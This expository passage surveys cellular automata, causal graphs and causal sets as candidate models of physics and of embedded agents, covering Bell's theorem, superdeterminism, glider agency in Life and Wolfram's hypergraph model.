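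't Hooft has continued this program. *The Hidden Ontological Variable in Quantum Harmonic Oscillators* (2024) matches a quantum oscillator, such as an idealized pendulum, to a classical particle moving around a circle. In Scientific American's *Quantum Physics Is on the Wrong Track* (2025), 't Hooft still argues that the world is local and deterministic but says this model drew very few reactions. Most examples so far are systems that do not interact. 't Hooft acknowledges in the 2014 book that most of them lose their classical counterpart once interactions are added, unless one accepts negative-energy states, and that nobody has found a classical counterpart for the Standard Model.

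The choice of rule matters even though some rules are universal. Fredkin cites a two-state rule on a two-dimensional grid, due to Edwin Banks, that can simulate every other cellular automaton in any number of dimensions. But neighbouring places in the simulated world may lie far apart on the grid, and one step of its time may take many steps of the rule. The hypothesis then constrains space and locality little more than a bare program does. 't Hooft asks for a rule under which every starting configuration describes a physically possible situation. This would exclude most simulations, because a universal rule simulates a given world only from specially prepared configurations.

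### Preferred directions and a state of rest

The laws of physics seem to be the same in every direction, but a grid has preferred directions. In Life, the effects of changing one cell can spread no farther than a square that grows with each step. The square's corners are √2 times as far from the cell as the middles of its sides, so the speed limit is about 41 percent higher along the diagonals. Feynman accepts that the speed of light in a lattice universe might vary slightly with direction, but adds that experiments already tightly limit the variation.

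Lattice gases show how a grid's directions can stop mattering at large scales. In these automata, particles hop between neighbouring sites and collide according to fixed rules. Averaged over many cells, they flow like a fluid. The flow of momentum in a given direction depends on a sum over the directions in which particles can hop. Each term is the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between the hop direction and the given direction. On a square grid, which has four hop directions, the sum is 2 along a grid line but only 1 along a diagonal, so the fluid behaves differently along each. On a triangular grid, which has six, the sum is 9/4 in every direction.

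In 1986, Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau used a triangular grid to obtain the standard equations of fluid flow, which have no preferred direction. In their model, this symmetry holds only for large-scale averages. A sum of sixth powers of velocity components would still reveal the grid's six directions, and anyone who could see single cells would see the grid.

An automaton can also lack a symmetry that its local rules have. Rule 110 is not symmetric between left and right. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) reproduces it by alternating three symmetric rules along a line, so the asymmetry comes from their order. From random starting configurations, the system settles into Rule 110 more than 90 percent of the time. Noronha concludes that automaton models of particle physics need not build the observed difference between left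 and right into their local rules.

Relativity creates a harder problem. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and no experiment shows that any of them is right. But all cells in a cellular automaton update together, so its steps define a single correct notion of simultaneity, and its grid defines what it means to be at rest. A spaceship in our universe can travel at any speed below that of light and works the same way at each, whereas a glider in the Game of Life always moves one cell diagonally every four steps. No version of the glider stands still or moves at half that speed.

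't Hooft concedes that a typical cellular automaton does not come close to having Lorentz symmetry, which relates observers in uniform relative motion, and suspects that explaining this symmetry will require a complete theory of quantum gravity. Fredkin argues that a fixed background is unavoidable because a particle that keeps its velocity must carry information about that velocity, and the rule can use the information only if the velocity is relative to something. He admits that experiments have failed to detect such a background. An automaton could still be correct if its background were undetectable at large scales, as the directions of a triangular grid are in the large-scale flow, but none of these proposals includes a rule that achieves this.

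### Bell's theorem

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no theory of a certain broad class can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. The usual modern version considers a source that sends one photon to Alice and another to Bob. Alice sets a polarizing filter to one of two angles, a or a′, and records +1 or −1 depending on what the photon does. Bob does the same with b or b′. Write A, A′, B and B′ for the results at these settings. After many runs they calculate

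S = ⟨AB⟩ + ⟨A′B⟩ + ⟨AB′⟩ − ⟨A′B′⟩,

where ⟨AB⟩ is the average product of their results when they used a and b. Suppose that the following premises hold:

- Determinism: the state of the photons and the filters fixes each result, so every pair of photons has a definite value for A, A′, B and B′.
- Locality: Alice's result does not depend on Bob's setting, and Bob's does not depend on Alice's.
- Measurement independence: the settings are not correlated with the hidden state of the photons.

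For each pair, the quantity to be averaged is A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′). Since B and B′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is 2 or −2, so its average, S, cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics gives ⟨AB⟩ = cos 2(a − b). With a = 22.5°, a′ = −22.5°, b = 0° and b′ = 45°, S is 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments agree with quantum mechanics.

A cellular automaton is deterministic by definition. It is also local if its grid corresponds to physical space and Alice and Bob are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Feynman found that a local classical computer cannot reproduce the quantum probabilities even if it uses randomness, so letting the cells update at random would not reproduce them either. A classical automaton must therefore give up locality or measurement independence to do so.

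Wolfram gives up locality by allowing long threads to form in the network when two particles collide and to keep connecting them after they separate. He also wants the rules to be deterministic and causally invariant, meaning that they lead to the same network of causes and effects whatever the order of the updates. Causal invariance is meant to give rise to relativity. Aaronson argues that these requirements conflict.

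The argument uses a game in which Alice and Bob each receive a random bit and, without communicating, each answer with a bit. If both received 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. No strategy based on local hidden variables wins more than 75 percent of the time, but Aaronson describes a quantum strategy that wins about 80 percent. If relativity holds, some observers see Alice answer before anything happens to Bob's part of the network, and others see Bob answer first, so the rules must allow both orders. In either order, the first player's answer cannot depend on the second player's bit. Causal invariance makes the answers the same in both orders, so neither answer ever depends on the other player's bit. Alice and Bob are therefore using a local strategy and cannot win more than 75 percent of the time.

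Todd Rowland, who worked for Wolfram, replied that one update might cover both ends of a thread, so that neither measurement comes first. Aaronson answered that such an update would be a single event in two distant places. Only some observers would regard the changes at both ends as simultaneous, and those observers would be privileged, contrary to relativity.

### Settings correlated with the photons

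Aaronson's argument assumes that the players' bits are independent of everything else. 't Hooft rejects measurement independence instead. In a deterministic universe, the choices of Alice and Bob follow from earlier states, as the photons do, and all of them share a common past. Physicists call this position superdeterminism. 't Hooft calculates what correlation it would need. Let c be the hidden polarization of both photons, and let a result be +1 if c is within 45° of the filter's angle and −1 otherwise. If c is equally likely to be any angle, filters 22.5° apart give matching results 75 percent of the time, and S is exactly 2. 't Hooft instead gives c the probability density

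W(c | a, b) = ½ |sin(4c − 2a − 2b)|.

This makes the photons less likely to have polarizations for which the results would differ. The results then match about 85 percent of the time, and S rises to 2.83. The correlation appears only when we consider a, b and c together, because averaging over any one of them leaves the other two independent.

't Hooft calls W the "mouse dropping function", after a critic's suggestion that Alice and Bob could choose their settings by counting the droppings of two mice. The photons would then have to be correlated with the droppings. If Alice and Bob used light from quasars on opposite sides of the sky, the correlation would have to date back to the early universe. 't Hooft finds this mysterious but not impossible, and notes that ordinary liquids near a critical point also have correlations over relatively long distances.

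However, 't Hooft obtained W by assuming the quantum result and working backwards. The formula shows what correlation would give that result, but not that any local rule and starting configuration produce the correlation. Dropping measurement independence also raises a problem outside quantum physics. Drug trials assign patients at random because we assume the assignment is unrelated to their health, and a superdeterminist has to explain why this kind of independence holds in drug trials but fails for photons. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) treats superdeterminism as logically consistent but questions whether Alice and Bob would still be making choices.

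*The Dirac Equation, Mass and Arithmetic by Permutations of Automaton States* (2025) continues 't Hooft's approach with model universes made of two-state cells. According to the paper, no model of this type yet produces quantum fluctuations deterministically.

Quantum computers could provide another test. A full description of 1,000 quantum bits takes 2^1000 (about 10^301) amplitudes. If cells and time steps have the smallest sizes that Fredkin considers, the observable universe has had only about 10^246 cell updates since the big bang. A large quantum computer that solved problems for which no classical shortcut exists would therefore be strong evidence against a classical automaton as a model of physics. Wolfram suspected that the expected advantage of quantum computers came from idealizations in the theory.

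Aaronson thinks it is more natural to make the automaton quantum mechanical. Such an automaton still has a grid and a uniform local rule, but its state is a superposition of configurations. It can violate Bell's bound without threads or correlated settings. However, its cells no longer have the definite states that Fredkin, Wolfram and 't Hooft wanted.

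## Finding a reasoner inside a cellular automaton

The rule table of a cellular automaton determines each cell's next state, but it doesn't label any cells as an agent or its sensors, or any change of state as an action. This makes automata useful for studying agents that are part of their world, because anyone looking for an agent in the grid has to define what counts as one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly asks anyone who attributes agency to a system to specify how the system is organized, which interventions would test the claim, and under what conditions the system survives.

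### The glider as a minimal agent

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer uses the glider in Conway's Game of Life as a simple model of an organism. He draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts. In their theory, a system "knows" its surroundings only through the changes it can undergo without disintegrating. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer worked out all such changes for a glider.

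A glider alternates between two shapes, the wedge and the rocket. Each has four orientations and two mirror images, which makes 16 states. Beer includes the dead cells that touch the live ones, because the glider needs them to be dead. Another 24 cells surround these, and they can hold 2^24 = 16,777,216 patterns. Beer placed each shape in every one of these surroundings and ran Life for one step. About 99.6 percent of the surroundings destroy a wedge, and 99.9 percent destroy a rocket. The rest fall into six classes, which Beer labels by colour:

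| Shape | Class | Number of surroundings | Direction of travel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | black | 8,320 | Unchanged (this class includes empty surroundings) |
| Wedge | blue | 21,112 | Unchanged, but the glider stays a wedge |
| Wedge | brown | 8,192 | Reversed |
| Wedge | orange | 34,816 | Reversed |
| Rocket | gray | 15,456 | Unchanged (this class includes empty surroundings) |
| Rocket | green | 7,040 | Reflected horizontally or vertically |

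All the surroundings in a class turn a given glider state into the same next state, so that next state does not show which of them was present. Beer derives the classes from the rule of Life. In the brown class, for example, the wedge gives one dead cell three live neighbours, which would normally make it live. The class requires that cell to stay dead, so one particular cell in the surroundings must be live to raise the count to four.

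Beer also let the surroundings evolve by themselves in an otherwise empty grid. A wedge survives one step in 72,440 surroundings, but it survives a second step in only 4,458 of them and more than ten steps in only 2,241. The next ring out contains 32 cells, which brings the number of possible surroundings to 2^56, too many to check one by one. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) found every possible life of a glider on sufficiently small grids and located these lives in the graph of all the grid's states.

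These results depend partly on the observer's choices. Beer points out that a glider cannot detect its own orientation or whether it is a mirror image. If we ignore both, only two states remain and the six classes shrink to four. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul make a similar point about death in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They count any disruption of the glider's organization as its end, but the boundary between life and death would move if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as a survivor.

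### Agents as patterns in space and time

Formal models of agents usually split the world into two fixed parts, an agent and an environment, that influence each other. Martin Biehl explains in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* why this does not work for gliders. A grid can contain one glider and, farther along its path, a second that looks exactly as the first will look 17 steps later. A function that reads "the state of the glider" from the grid would then have two possible outputs. A fixed split also cannot represent gliders that appear and disappear during a run.

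Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, represent agents as patterns in space and time. Such a pattern specifies the states of some cells at some moments, and the cells can differ from one moment to the next. Most patterns are arbitrary collections, so we need a criterion for which ones count as entities. One criterion, which Biehl (2017) develops in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, is complete local integration. We divide a pattern x into parts x₁, …, xₙ and calculate

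log2 [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ].

The pattern's integration is the smallest value across all the ways of dividing it. If the integration is positive, the pattern's parts occur together more often than they would by chance, however we divide it.

Suppose that all eight starting states are equally likely in the three-cell ring, where the digits move one place to the right at each step. The pattern "cell 1 holds a 1 now, and cell 2 holds a 1 at the next step" has two parts, each with probability 1/2. The whole pattern also has probability 1/2, because the second 1 is the first one after it has moved. The integration is log2(½ / ¼) = 1 bit, so the moving digit is an entity. Two 1s side by side at the same moment have a joint probability of 1/4 and an integration of 0, so they are not an entity.

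Biehl and Polani define actions by comparing possible histories. An entity acts if another entity could occupy the same cells in the same surroundings and then differ at the next step, so that no one could predict from the surroundings alone which would happen. To define perception, they hold an entity's past fixed and group its possible surroundings by their effect on its future. By these definitions, a moving 1 in the ring acts, because a 0 in its place would have led to a 0 at the next step. It perceives nothing, because the other cells never affect it.

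The definition of action requires so little that a single digit can act. Biehl and Polani do not require actions to have a purpose, and they leave goals to future work. They also call the choice of entities "largely independent" of the definitions of action and perception. Both the integration measure and the definition of action need more than one possible history. If there were only one, every pattern in it would have probability 1 and integration 0, and no entity would ever act.

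### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, begin with a goal and ask which starting pattern would achieve it best. In their Life example, a designer fills a small square of cells, and the rule of Life then computes everything the agent does. Let π₁ be the contents of the square, πₜ the agent's state at step t, and ρ the designer's probabilities for what the environment will do. The value of a sequence of past states is

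V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

summed over the possible πₜ. Here u scores the sequence so far, and γₜ sets how much step t matters. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among those below a chosen length. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations.

For example, u could be 1 while a pattern called the agent's "heart" stays intact, and 0 afterwards. If gliders from outside can destroy the heart, the best starting pattern may have to detect and avoid them. But once the agent and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them may disappear. After that, πₜ is only the part of the grid that u takes as input, which could be all of it. Orseau and Ring ask whether the starting pattern, the scoring function or something else defines who the agent is, but leave the question open. Their formula ranks starting patterns but gives no practical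 way to find the best one, and they admit that we know too little about the ρ of our own universe.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* restores the boundary by labeling some cells as inputs, some as outputs and some as the agent's internal state. The paper proves that if the input cells are exactly the outside cells that affect the internal ones over some number of steps, the labeled cells are equivalent to an ordinary agent in a world it only partly observes. In Life, the outside cells that affect a block over one step are the ring of cells around it. A block of dead cells can therefore meet the condition as well as a computer can, but a glider can meet it only briefly because it moves away from the labeled cells, which stay in place.

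### Control without inputs or outputs

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, looks for agents by their influence. Flint considers a grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells that starts at random except for one corner of 10^20 by 10^20 cells, and asks whether we can choose that corner's contents so that the whole grid resembles a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps. Flint suggests building an AI in the corner, and conjectures that any solution would have to work through perception, cognition and action much like an AI's. This kind of influence could define an agent without specifying its observations.

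The answer cannot be yes for every random start. Richard Kennaway pointed out in the comments on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, with empty space between. The grid would then stay symmetric forever and could never form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore asks only for success in at least 99 percent of random starts.

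Rival AIs are unlikely to be a problem. According to a rule of thumb from another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, a random grid of A cells probably contains any given pattern of up to log2(A) cells. For Flint's grid that is about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 square. The main obstacle is "ash", the small stable or repeating patterns that a random region settles into. When commenters fired gliders at ash in simulations, more ash built up. Experiments in 2021 made it seem much more likely that ash can be cleared, but did not prove it.

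Even if a method for controlling a large region exists, it may not require intelligence. One commenter argued that ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a single routine fixed in advance could clear it across the whole grid. Paul Christiano raised a different problem for worlds with reversible laws, where two different configurations never lead to the same one. There are far more random starts than configurations resembling a smiley face, so most starts cannot end in one. Whether a small pattern can control a large region therefore depends on the pattern, the rule and what fills the rest of the grid.

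### Gliders as the thing valued

An agent might also care about gliders without being one or observing any. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* defines a goal of this kind for any cellular automaton. A partial history consists of a finite set of cells at particular times, together with their states. It counts only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is closed under looking back in time. If it includes a cell at some step, it also includes all the earlier cells that determine that cell's state, back to the start.
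2. It agrees with the update computation. Each later state is what the automaton's rule gives, and the physical world actually carries out that computation.

Suppose we want to count a glider that occupies a block of 3 by 3 cells at step 4. Each step back adds a border one cell wide, so the history must include a block of 5 by 5 cells at step 3, 7 by 7 at step 2, 9 by 9 at step 1 and 11 by 11 at the start, for a total of 285 cells. The history fails the first condition if it leaves out one cell of the starting block, and the second if it shows the glider standing still.

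The physical world need not be a Life grid, since a computer that runs Life can carry out the computation. The goal assigns a loss to every complete history, lower for those with more gliders. To evaluate a partial history, such as a run that stops at step 4, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. The world's loss is that of its best partial history. If a world runs two separate grids, one full of gliders and one empty, only the full one matters, so adding a few gliders to the empty grid would not reduce the loss. The essay describes consequences like this as odd and leaves open whether to accept them or change the theory.

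The agent also needs a definition of a glider. If the definition covers only the nine cells of the block, a wedge with live cells next to it counts as a glider, even if it falls apart at the next step. Beer's definition also requires the border of dead cells, so it excludes this wedge. The number of gliders in the same partial history can therefore depend on the definition.

### One run, several observers

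A complete run fixes the state of every cell at every step, but that may not settle who observes what. We can test this on the glider pictured in the previous section. If the observer is the glider as Beer defines it, its surroundings are empty at every step.

If the observer is instead the third cell in the third row, we can use Biehl and Polani's rule for an agent with a fixed location. The rule treats surroundings as the same observation if they would have the same effect on the agent whatever its present state. A cell in Life has 256 possible surroundings, which form three groups: 28 with two live neighbours, 56 with three and 172 with any other number. From step 0 to step 3, this cell's observations are "two", "three", "three" and "other". If the observer is the whole grid, it has no surroundings and so observes nothing.

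Once we choose an observer, the run determines all these observations, but it does not determine which observer to choose. A good definition of an agent might rule out the single cell, but the definitions in these studies disagree. Beer's includes the glider, whereas Flint's excludes it because a glider does not go on to control the grid. A single cell can meet the condition in *The World Is Bigger!*.

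Most of these tests also use more than one run. Beer puts the glider in surroundings it never encountered, Biehl and Polani compare alternative histories, and Flint varies the contents of the rest of the grid. We can calculate these alternatives from the automaton's rule, but not from a world hypothesis that consists only of a printed history.

Even if gliders counted as observers, a grid with a thousand of them would leave open which one is the reasoner, and specifying it would make the observer program longer. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent instead locates itself by finding where the world runs the agent's own source code. It therefore doesn't need a bridge rule that names a place in the grid, but it must already know its code, because neither the automaton's rule nor its run identifies which program is the agent's.

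## Causal graphs as worlds

A cellular automaton has a fixed grid and a single clock, and both are hard to reconcile with relativity. One way to avoid them is to describe a world only by which events influence which. The result is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Researchers use the name "causal graph" for three different objects of this kind:

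| Object | Node | Arrow from A to B | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A variable | B's value depends directly on A's | A mechanism for each node |
| Causal set | An event with no properties of its own | A comes before B | None |
| Wolfram's causal graph | One application of a rewriting rule | B uses something that A produced | The rule and the structure it rewrites |

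### Worlds made of mechanisms

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed structural causal models as a general account of cause and effect. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows leading to it. Its mechanism is a function that computes its value from its parents' values and perhaps a random input of its own. If the random inputs are independent, the probability of a complete set of values is

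P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

In the 2012 essay *Causal Universes*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that only worlds whose events form a causal graph without loops may be real. Conway's Game of Life has this structure, since each cell's state has nine parents: the states of the cell and its eight neighbours one step earlier. Most of the magic in the Harry Potter novels fits too, because a wand that lifts a rock is a cause with an effect. The exception is the Time-Turner, which takes its user back an hour without changing history. Events at 8 p.m. then depend on events at 9 p.m., which depend on events at 8 p.m., so the graph contains a loop.

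Yudkowsky builds a small version of this in Life, on a four-by-four grid that lasts for three steps. At step 2, one cell takes its state from its own state at step 3 instead of from its neighbours at step 1. Its eight neighbours get their step 2 states in the usual way. If exactly two of them are live, the cell keeps its state from step 2 to step 3, so either state is consistent and the law allows two histories. If three are live, only "live" is consistent, and for any other number only "dead" is. If the cell instead took the opposite of its later state, two live neighbours would leave no consistent history.

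A computer can still find the allowed histories by checking every candidate. Sixteen cells over three steps take 48 bits, so there are 2^48 candidates, or about 281 trillion. Yudkowsky calls a world specified this way "logical" rather than "causal". Logical worlds seem far more numerous, yet ours appears to be causal, and he takes this as a hint about what can be real. The hint is weak, because beings who rely on memory may arise mainly in causal worlds regardless of what other worlds exist. Yudkowsky also warns against giving time travel a probability of zero, since no later evidence could raise it.

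A reader argued in the comments on *Causal Universes* that the important property is locality, meaning that each node has few parents. We can draw the Time-Turner world without a loop if the moment of the traveller's arrival depends on the whole range of possible later histories. More generally, we can model any probability distribution over a finite list of variables without loops by drawing an arrow from each variable to every later one. The ban on loops therefore excludes no distribution over histories unless we also limit the number of parents.

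Yudkowsky points out that a discrete graph also cannot describe the Standard Model, in which space is continuous. He sketches a continuous analogue in which what happens at a point depends only on a small neighbourhood of that point a short time earlier. The speed of light relates the size of the neighbourhood to the length of time.

### The ring drawn as a graph

In the three-cell ring, each cell copies the cell to its left, so every node after the start has one parent:

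```
Start        Step 1       Step 2       Step 3
cell 1  -->  cell 2  -->  cell 3  -->  cell 1  -->  ...
cell 2  -->  cell 3  -->  cell 1  -->  cell 2  -->  ...
cell 3  -->  cell 1  -->  cell 2  -->  cell 3  -->  ...
```

The graph consists of three separate chains, and the digit never changes along a chain. If we remove the cell names and step numbers, the drawing does not show that the chains belong to one ring or which way patterns move around it. The graph also no longer contains cell 1 as an object, because the cell's successive states lie on three different chains, so the bridge rule "read cell 1" refers to nothing. If the chains have no first node, we also cannot tell which nodes are simultaneous.

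The eight histories reduce to four, one for each possible number of 1s, because the starting states 100, 010 and 001 all give one chain of 1s and two chains of 0s. A causal set contains no digits, so all eight histories are the same as causal sets. Relativity gives us a reason to drop absolute simultaneity, but we still need something like the sensor to derive observations.

### Three graphs with the same probabilities

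Suppose X, Y and Z are bits. In the graph X → Y → Z, X is a fair coin toss, Y copies X with probability 0.9, and Z copies Y with probability 0.9. In X ← Y ← Z, Z is the coin toss, and Y copies Z and X copies Y with the same probability. In X ← Y → Z, Y is the coin toss, and X and Z each copy it with probability 0.9.

Each combination of values has the same probability in all three graphs. For example, the probability that all three bits are 1 is ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. X and Z are correlated in each graph but become independent once we know Y. Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent. X → Y ← Z is not equivalent to these three, because in that graph X and Z are independent until we learn Y.

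An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Setting Y to 1 separates the three graphs:

| Graph | Probability that X = 1 | Probability that Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A doctor can intervene on a patient from outside, but nobody can do this to a whole world. An experimenter who tosses a coin to set Y is part of the world, and the coin is one more node with an arrow to Y. The toss can still reveal the direction of the arrow between X and Y, because the coin will be correlated with X only if Y influences X. But this inference assumes that nothing else links the coin to X, the kind of assumption that 't Hooft rejects for photons. Other graphs may also be Markov equivalent to the enlarged graph.

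These three graphs are three observationally equivalent worlds if the arrows are part of what a world is, but one world with a multiplicity of three if only the probabilities matter. Adding a time order would select one of the graphs, since arrows run from earlier to later, but the graph was supposed to make a separate time order unnecessary.

Even interventions would not reveal every difference between mechanisms. Suppose U is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and compare a mechanism that sets Y equal to U with one that makes Y 1 exactly when X and U differ. Under both, Y is 1 half the time, whatever value an intervention gives X. The mechanisms differ only in what Y would have been on the same toss if X had been different.

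### Order plus number

In 1987 Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed that spacetime consists of discrete events and their causal order. Surya (2019), in *The causal set approach to quantum gravity*, defines a causal set by three conditions:

- The order has no loops.
- If x precedes y and y precedes z, then x precedes z.
- Only finitely many events lie between any two.

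*Spectral Spacetime Entropy for Quasifree Theories* (2026) describes a causal set as a directed acyclic graph or, equivalently, as a partial order. A partial order is transitive, so if X precedes Y and Y precedes Z, then X also precedes Z. Pearl's graphs don't follow this rule. Adding an arrow from X to Z in X → Y → Z changes a structural causal model, because Z may then depend on X even when we know Y.

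The proposal builds on a theorem about continuous spacetimes. Stephen Hawking, Andrew King and Patrick McCarthy proved one version in 1976, and David Malament extended it in *The class of continuous timelike curves determines the topology of spacetime* (1977). If the events of two spacetimes can be matched one to one while preserving which events a slower-than-light traveller could reach from which others, the spacetimes have the same geometry except for a scale factor that may vary from place to place. The theorem requires that both spacetimes have the same number of dimensions, that this number be more than two, and that neither spacetime contain two events with the same future or the same past.

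In four dimensions, ten numbers at each point describe the geometry, and the causal order fixes all but the one that sets the volume. In a causal set, the number of events in a region gives its volume, hence the slogan "order plus number gives geometry". However, the theorem does not prove this for discrete sets. Researchers conjecture that no causal set can approximate two spacetimes that differ noticeably at scales above the spacing of the events. Surya reports growing evidence for the conjecture, but no full proof.

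To obtain a causal set from a known spacetime, we scatter points in it at random and keep only their order. If the average density is ρ, the probability of finding n points in a region of volume V is

P(n) = (ρV)^n e^(−ρV) / n!.

The points must be scattered randomly because a grid that looks regular to one observer looks stretched to another in relative motion. Equal volumes may then hold seven points in one place and none in another. Random points have no preferred direction or state of rest, which solves a problem that the cellular automata described earlier did not. Random scattering can leave holes, but Surya cites an estimate that the probability of even one hole the size of an atomic nucleus in a region as large as our universe is about 10^252 × e^(−10^72).

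The drawback is that an event in flat, unbounded spacetime almost surely has infinitely many nearest neighbours. Most of them lie close to its light cone and, for any given observer, very far away. Such a world fails the locality test that requires each event to have few parents.

A causal set also contains no particles, so it has no obvious place for an observer. Rideout and Sorkin (2000), in *A Classical Sequential Growth Dynamics for Causal Sets*, show that one can rewrite their laws for causal sets as laws for two-valued quantities attached to the relations, and suggest that matter could arise from the order in this way. They do not identify anything in a causal set that could serve as a sensor.

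### A prior over causal sets

Rideout and Sorkin build a causal set one event at a time. A new event may follow existing events or be unrelated to them, but it cannot precede them. The order in which events are added has no physical meaning beyond the causal order itself, so it makes no sense to ask whether the set was a chain when it had eight events. They therefore require every order of adding events that produces a given causal set to have the same probability. They call this discrete general covariance, after the principle that coordinates in continuous spacetime have no physical meaning.

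The simplest model that meets their requirements is transitive percolation. Each new event follows each earlier event with probability p, and we then add any relations that transitivity implies. With q = 1 − p, the probability of a causal set of n events is

P = W p^L q^(n(n−1)/2 − R).

Here R is the number of relations and L is the number of links, which are relations that do not follow from others. W is the number of distinct birth-ordered versions of the set. Three events can form five causal sets:

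| Causal set | W | L | R | Probability | If p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relations | 1 | 0 | 0 | q³ | 1/8 |
| One relation plus an isolated event | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3pq² | 3/8 |
| One event before two unrelated ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | p²q | 1/8 |
| Two unrelated events before a third | 1 | 2 | 2 | p²q | 1/8 |
| A chain of three | 1 | 2 | 3 | p² | 1/4 |

Three events can form five different causal sets. The set with one relation plus an isolated event has three birth-ordered versions, because the isolated event can come first, second or third. The other four sets have one version each, so there are seven versions in total. The set with three versions has probability 1/5 if all five sets are equally likely, but 3/7 if all seven versions are equally likely.

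Discrete general covariance allows both numbers. The three versions have probability 1/15 each in one case and 1/7 each in the other, so the birth order makes no difference. But Rideout and Sorkin also require that only events in its past influence a birth, a condition they call Bell causality. This condition implies that the probability of adding an isolated event depends only on how many events already exist.

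Both uniform counts violate this condition. With seven equally likely versions, the third event is isolated with probability 1/3 if the first two are related, and 1/4 if they are not. With five equally likely sets, these probabilities are 1/7 and 3/8. Percolation gives q² whether or not the first two events are related.

Percolation still multiplies by W, so a causal set gains weight from birth orders that have no physical meaning, because the events are treated as distinguishable. Given two unrelated events, a third can follow either one, and Rideout and Sorkin count these as two possibilities even though they produce the same causal set. They remark that counting them as one appears to lead to a richer family of laws.

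Uniform counting has a worse problem in large worlds. Daniel Kleitman and Bruce Rothschild proved that almost all partial orders of n elements have just three layers, with about n/4 elements at the bottom, n/2 in the middle and n/4 at the top. A prior that gave every large causal set equal weight would therefore put almost all its probability on worlds with only three moments. Percolation avoids this, but its universes expand and collapse repeatedly, and it has no quantum interference. Rideout and Sorkin's full family of laws has one adjustable number for each stage of growth. The causal sets these laws produce do not readily resemble smooth spacetimes either, according to *Indications of de Sitter Spacetime from Classical Sequential Growth Dynamics* (2009).

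The formula compares only sets of the same size, so a prior over all finite worlds also needs a weight for each n.

### Wolfram's graph of updates

Stephen Wolfram's 2020 model also has no grid. Gorard (2020), in *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model*, argues that a cellular automaton has too much built-in structure to be a minimal model of the universe. As in Wolfram's 2002 model, space is a network and rules replace small pieces of it. The network is now a hypergraph, in which one connection can join any number of points. Each replacement is an event, and an arrow leads from event A to event B if B uses something A produced.

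For example, the Wolfram Physics Project's *A Class of Models with the Potential to Represent Fundamental Physics* applies the rule BA → AB, which swaps two adjacent letters, to strings. Starting from BABA, we can swap either the first pair or the second pair first. Both swaps together give ABAB, and a third swap turns it into AABB. The third swap uses the B from the first pair and the A from the second, so it depends on both earlier swaps. Both orders therefore give the same causal graph, in which two causally unrelated events lead to a third.

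A system is causally invariant if all possible orders of updates eventually give isomorphic causal graphs. One of Gorard's examples, with the rules AB → A and BA → B, does not have this property. Starting from ABA, the first rule gives AA, where neither rule applies. Using the second rule instead gives AB, which the first rule then turns into A. The causal graphs of these two histories are not isomorphic, since the first has one event and the second has two.

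Causal invariance requires confluence, which means that any two strings or hypergraphs reached from the same start can become identical through further updates. But *Pregeometric Spaces from Wolfram Model Rewriting Systems as Homotopy Types* (2021) notes that confluence is not sufficient. Gorard adds that the causal graphs may not match after any given finite number of steps, so causal invariance concerns the completed history.

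Gorard treats a change in the order of updates like a change of coordinates, so histories that differ only in this order describe the same world. It is less clear whether the hypergraph is also part of the world. *Algorithmic Causal Sets and the Wolfram Model* (2020) presents the hypergraph as structure beyond the causal order. For example, the rules A → A and A → AB, both starting from A, produce the same endless chain of events, but the string grows only under the second rule. If the world is just the causal graph, both rules describe the same world.

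A reasoner could weight Wolfram's worlds by the length of the rule and the starting hypergraph, much as it weights programs. Finding a rule that produces our physics is harder. Gorard derives a discrete form of Einstein's equations but assumes, among other things, that the rule preserves the number of dimensions at large scales. In *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, Aaronson objected that Wolfram's earlier version was vague about how relativity would emerge.

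Matter is a further difficulty. *Brainstorming about the geometric structures in the Wolfram model of fundamental physics* (2020) notes that studying electrons would require a rule that produces spinors, the mathematical objects that describe them. It also quotes Wolfram as saying that the overall framework is "not as directly amenable to experimental falsification" as a particular model.

### Both programs in 2025 and 2026

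Aaronson used Bell's theorem to criticize a version of Wolfram's model in which every order of updates had to give the same causal graph. The newer model keeps all the orders in one branching structure, called a multiway system. *Quantum Gates from Wolfram Model Multiway Rewriting Systems* (2025) uses such systems to represent the basic operations of a quantum computer. This work addresses the mathematics of quantum theory but does not select a rule for our universe.

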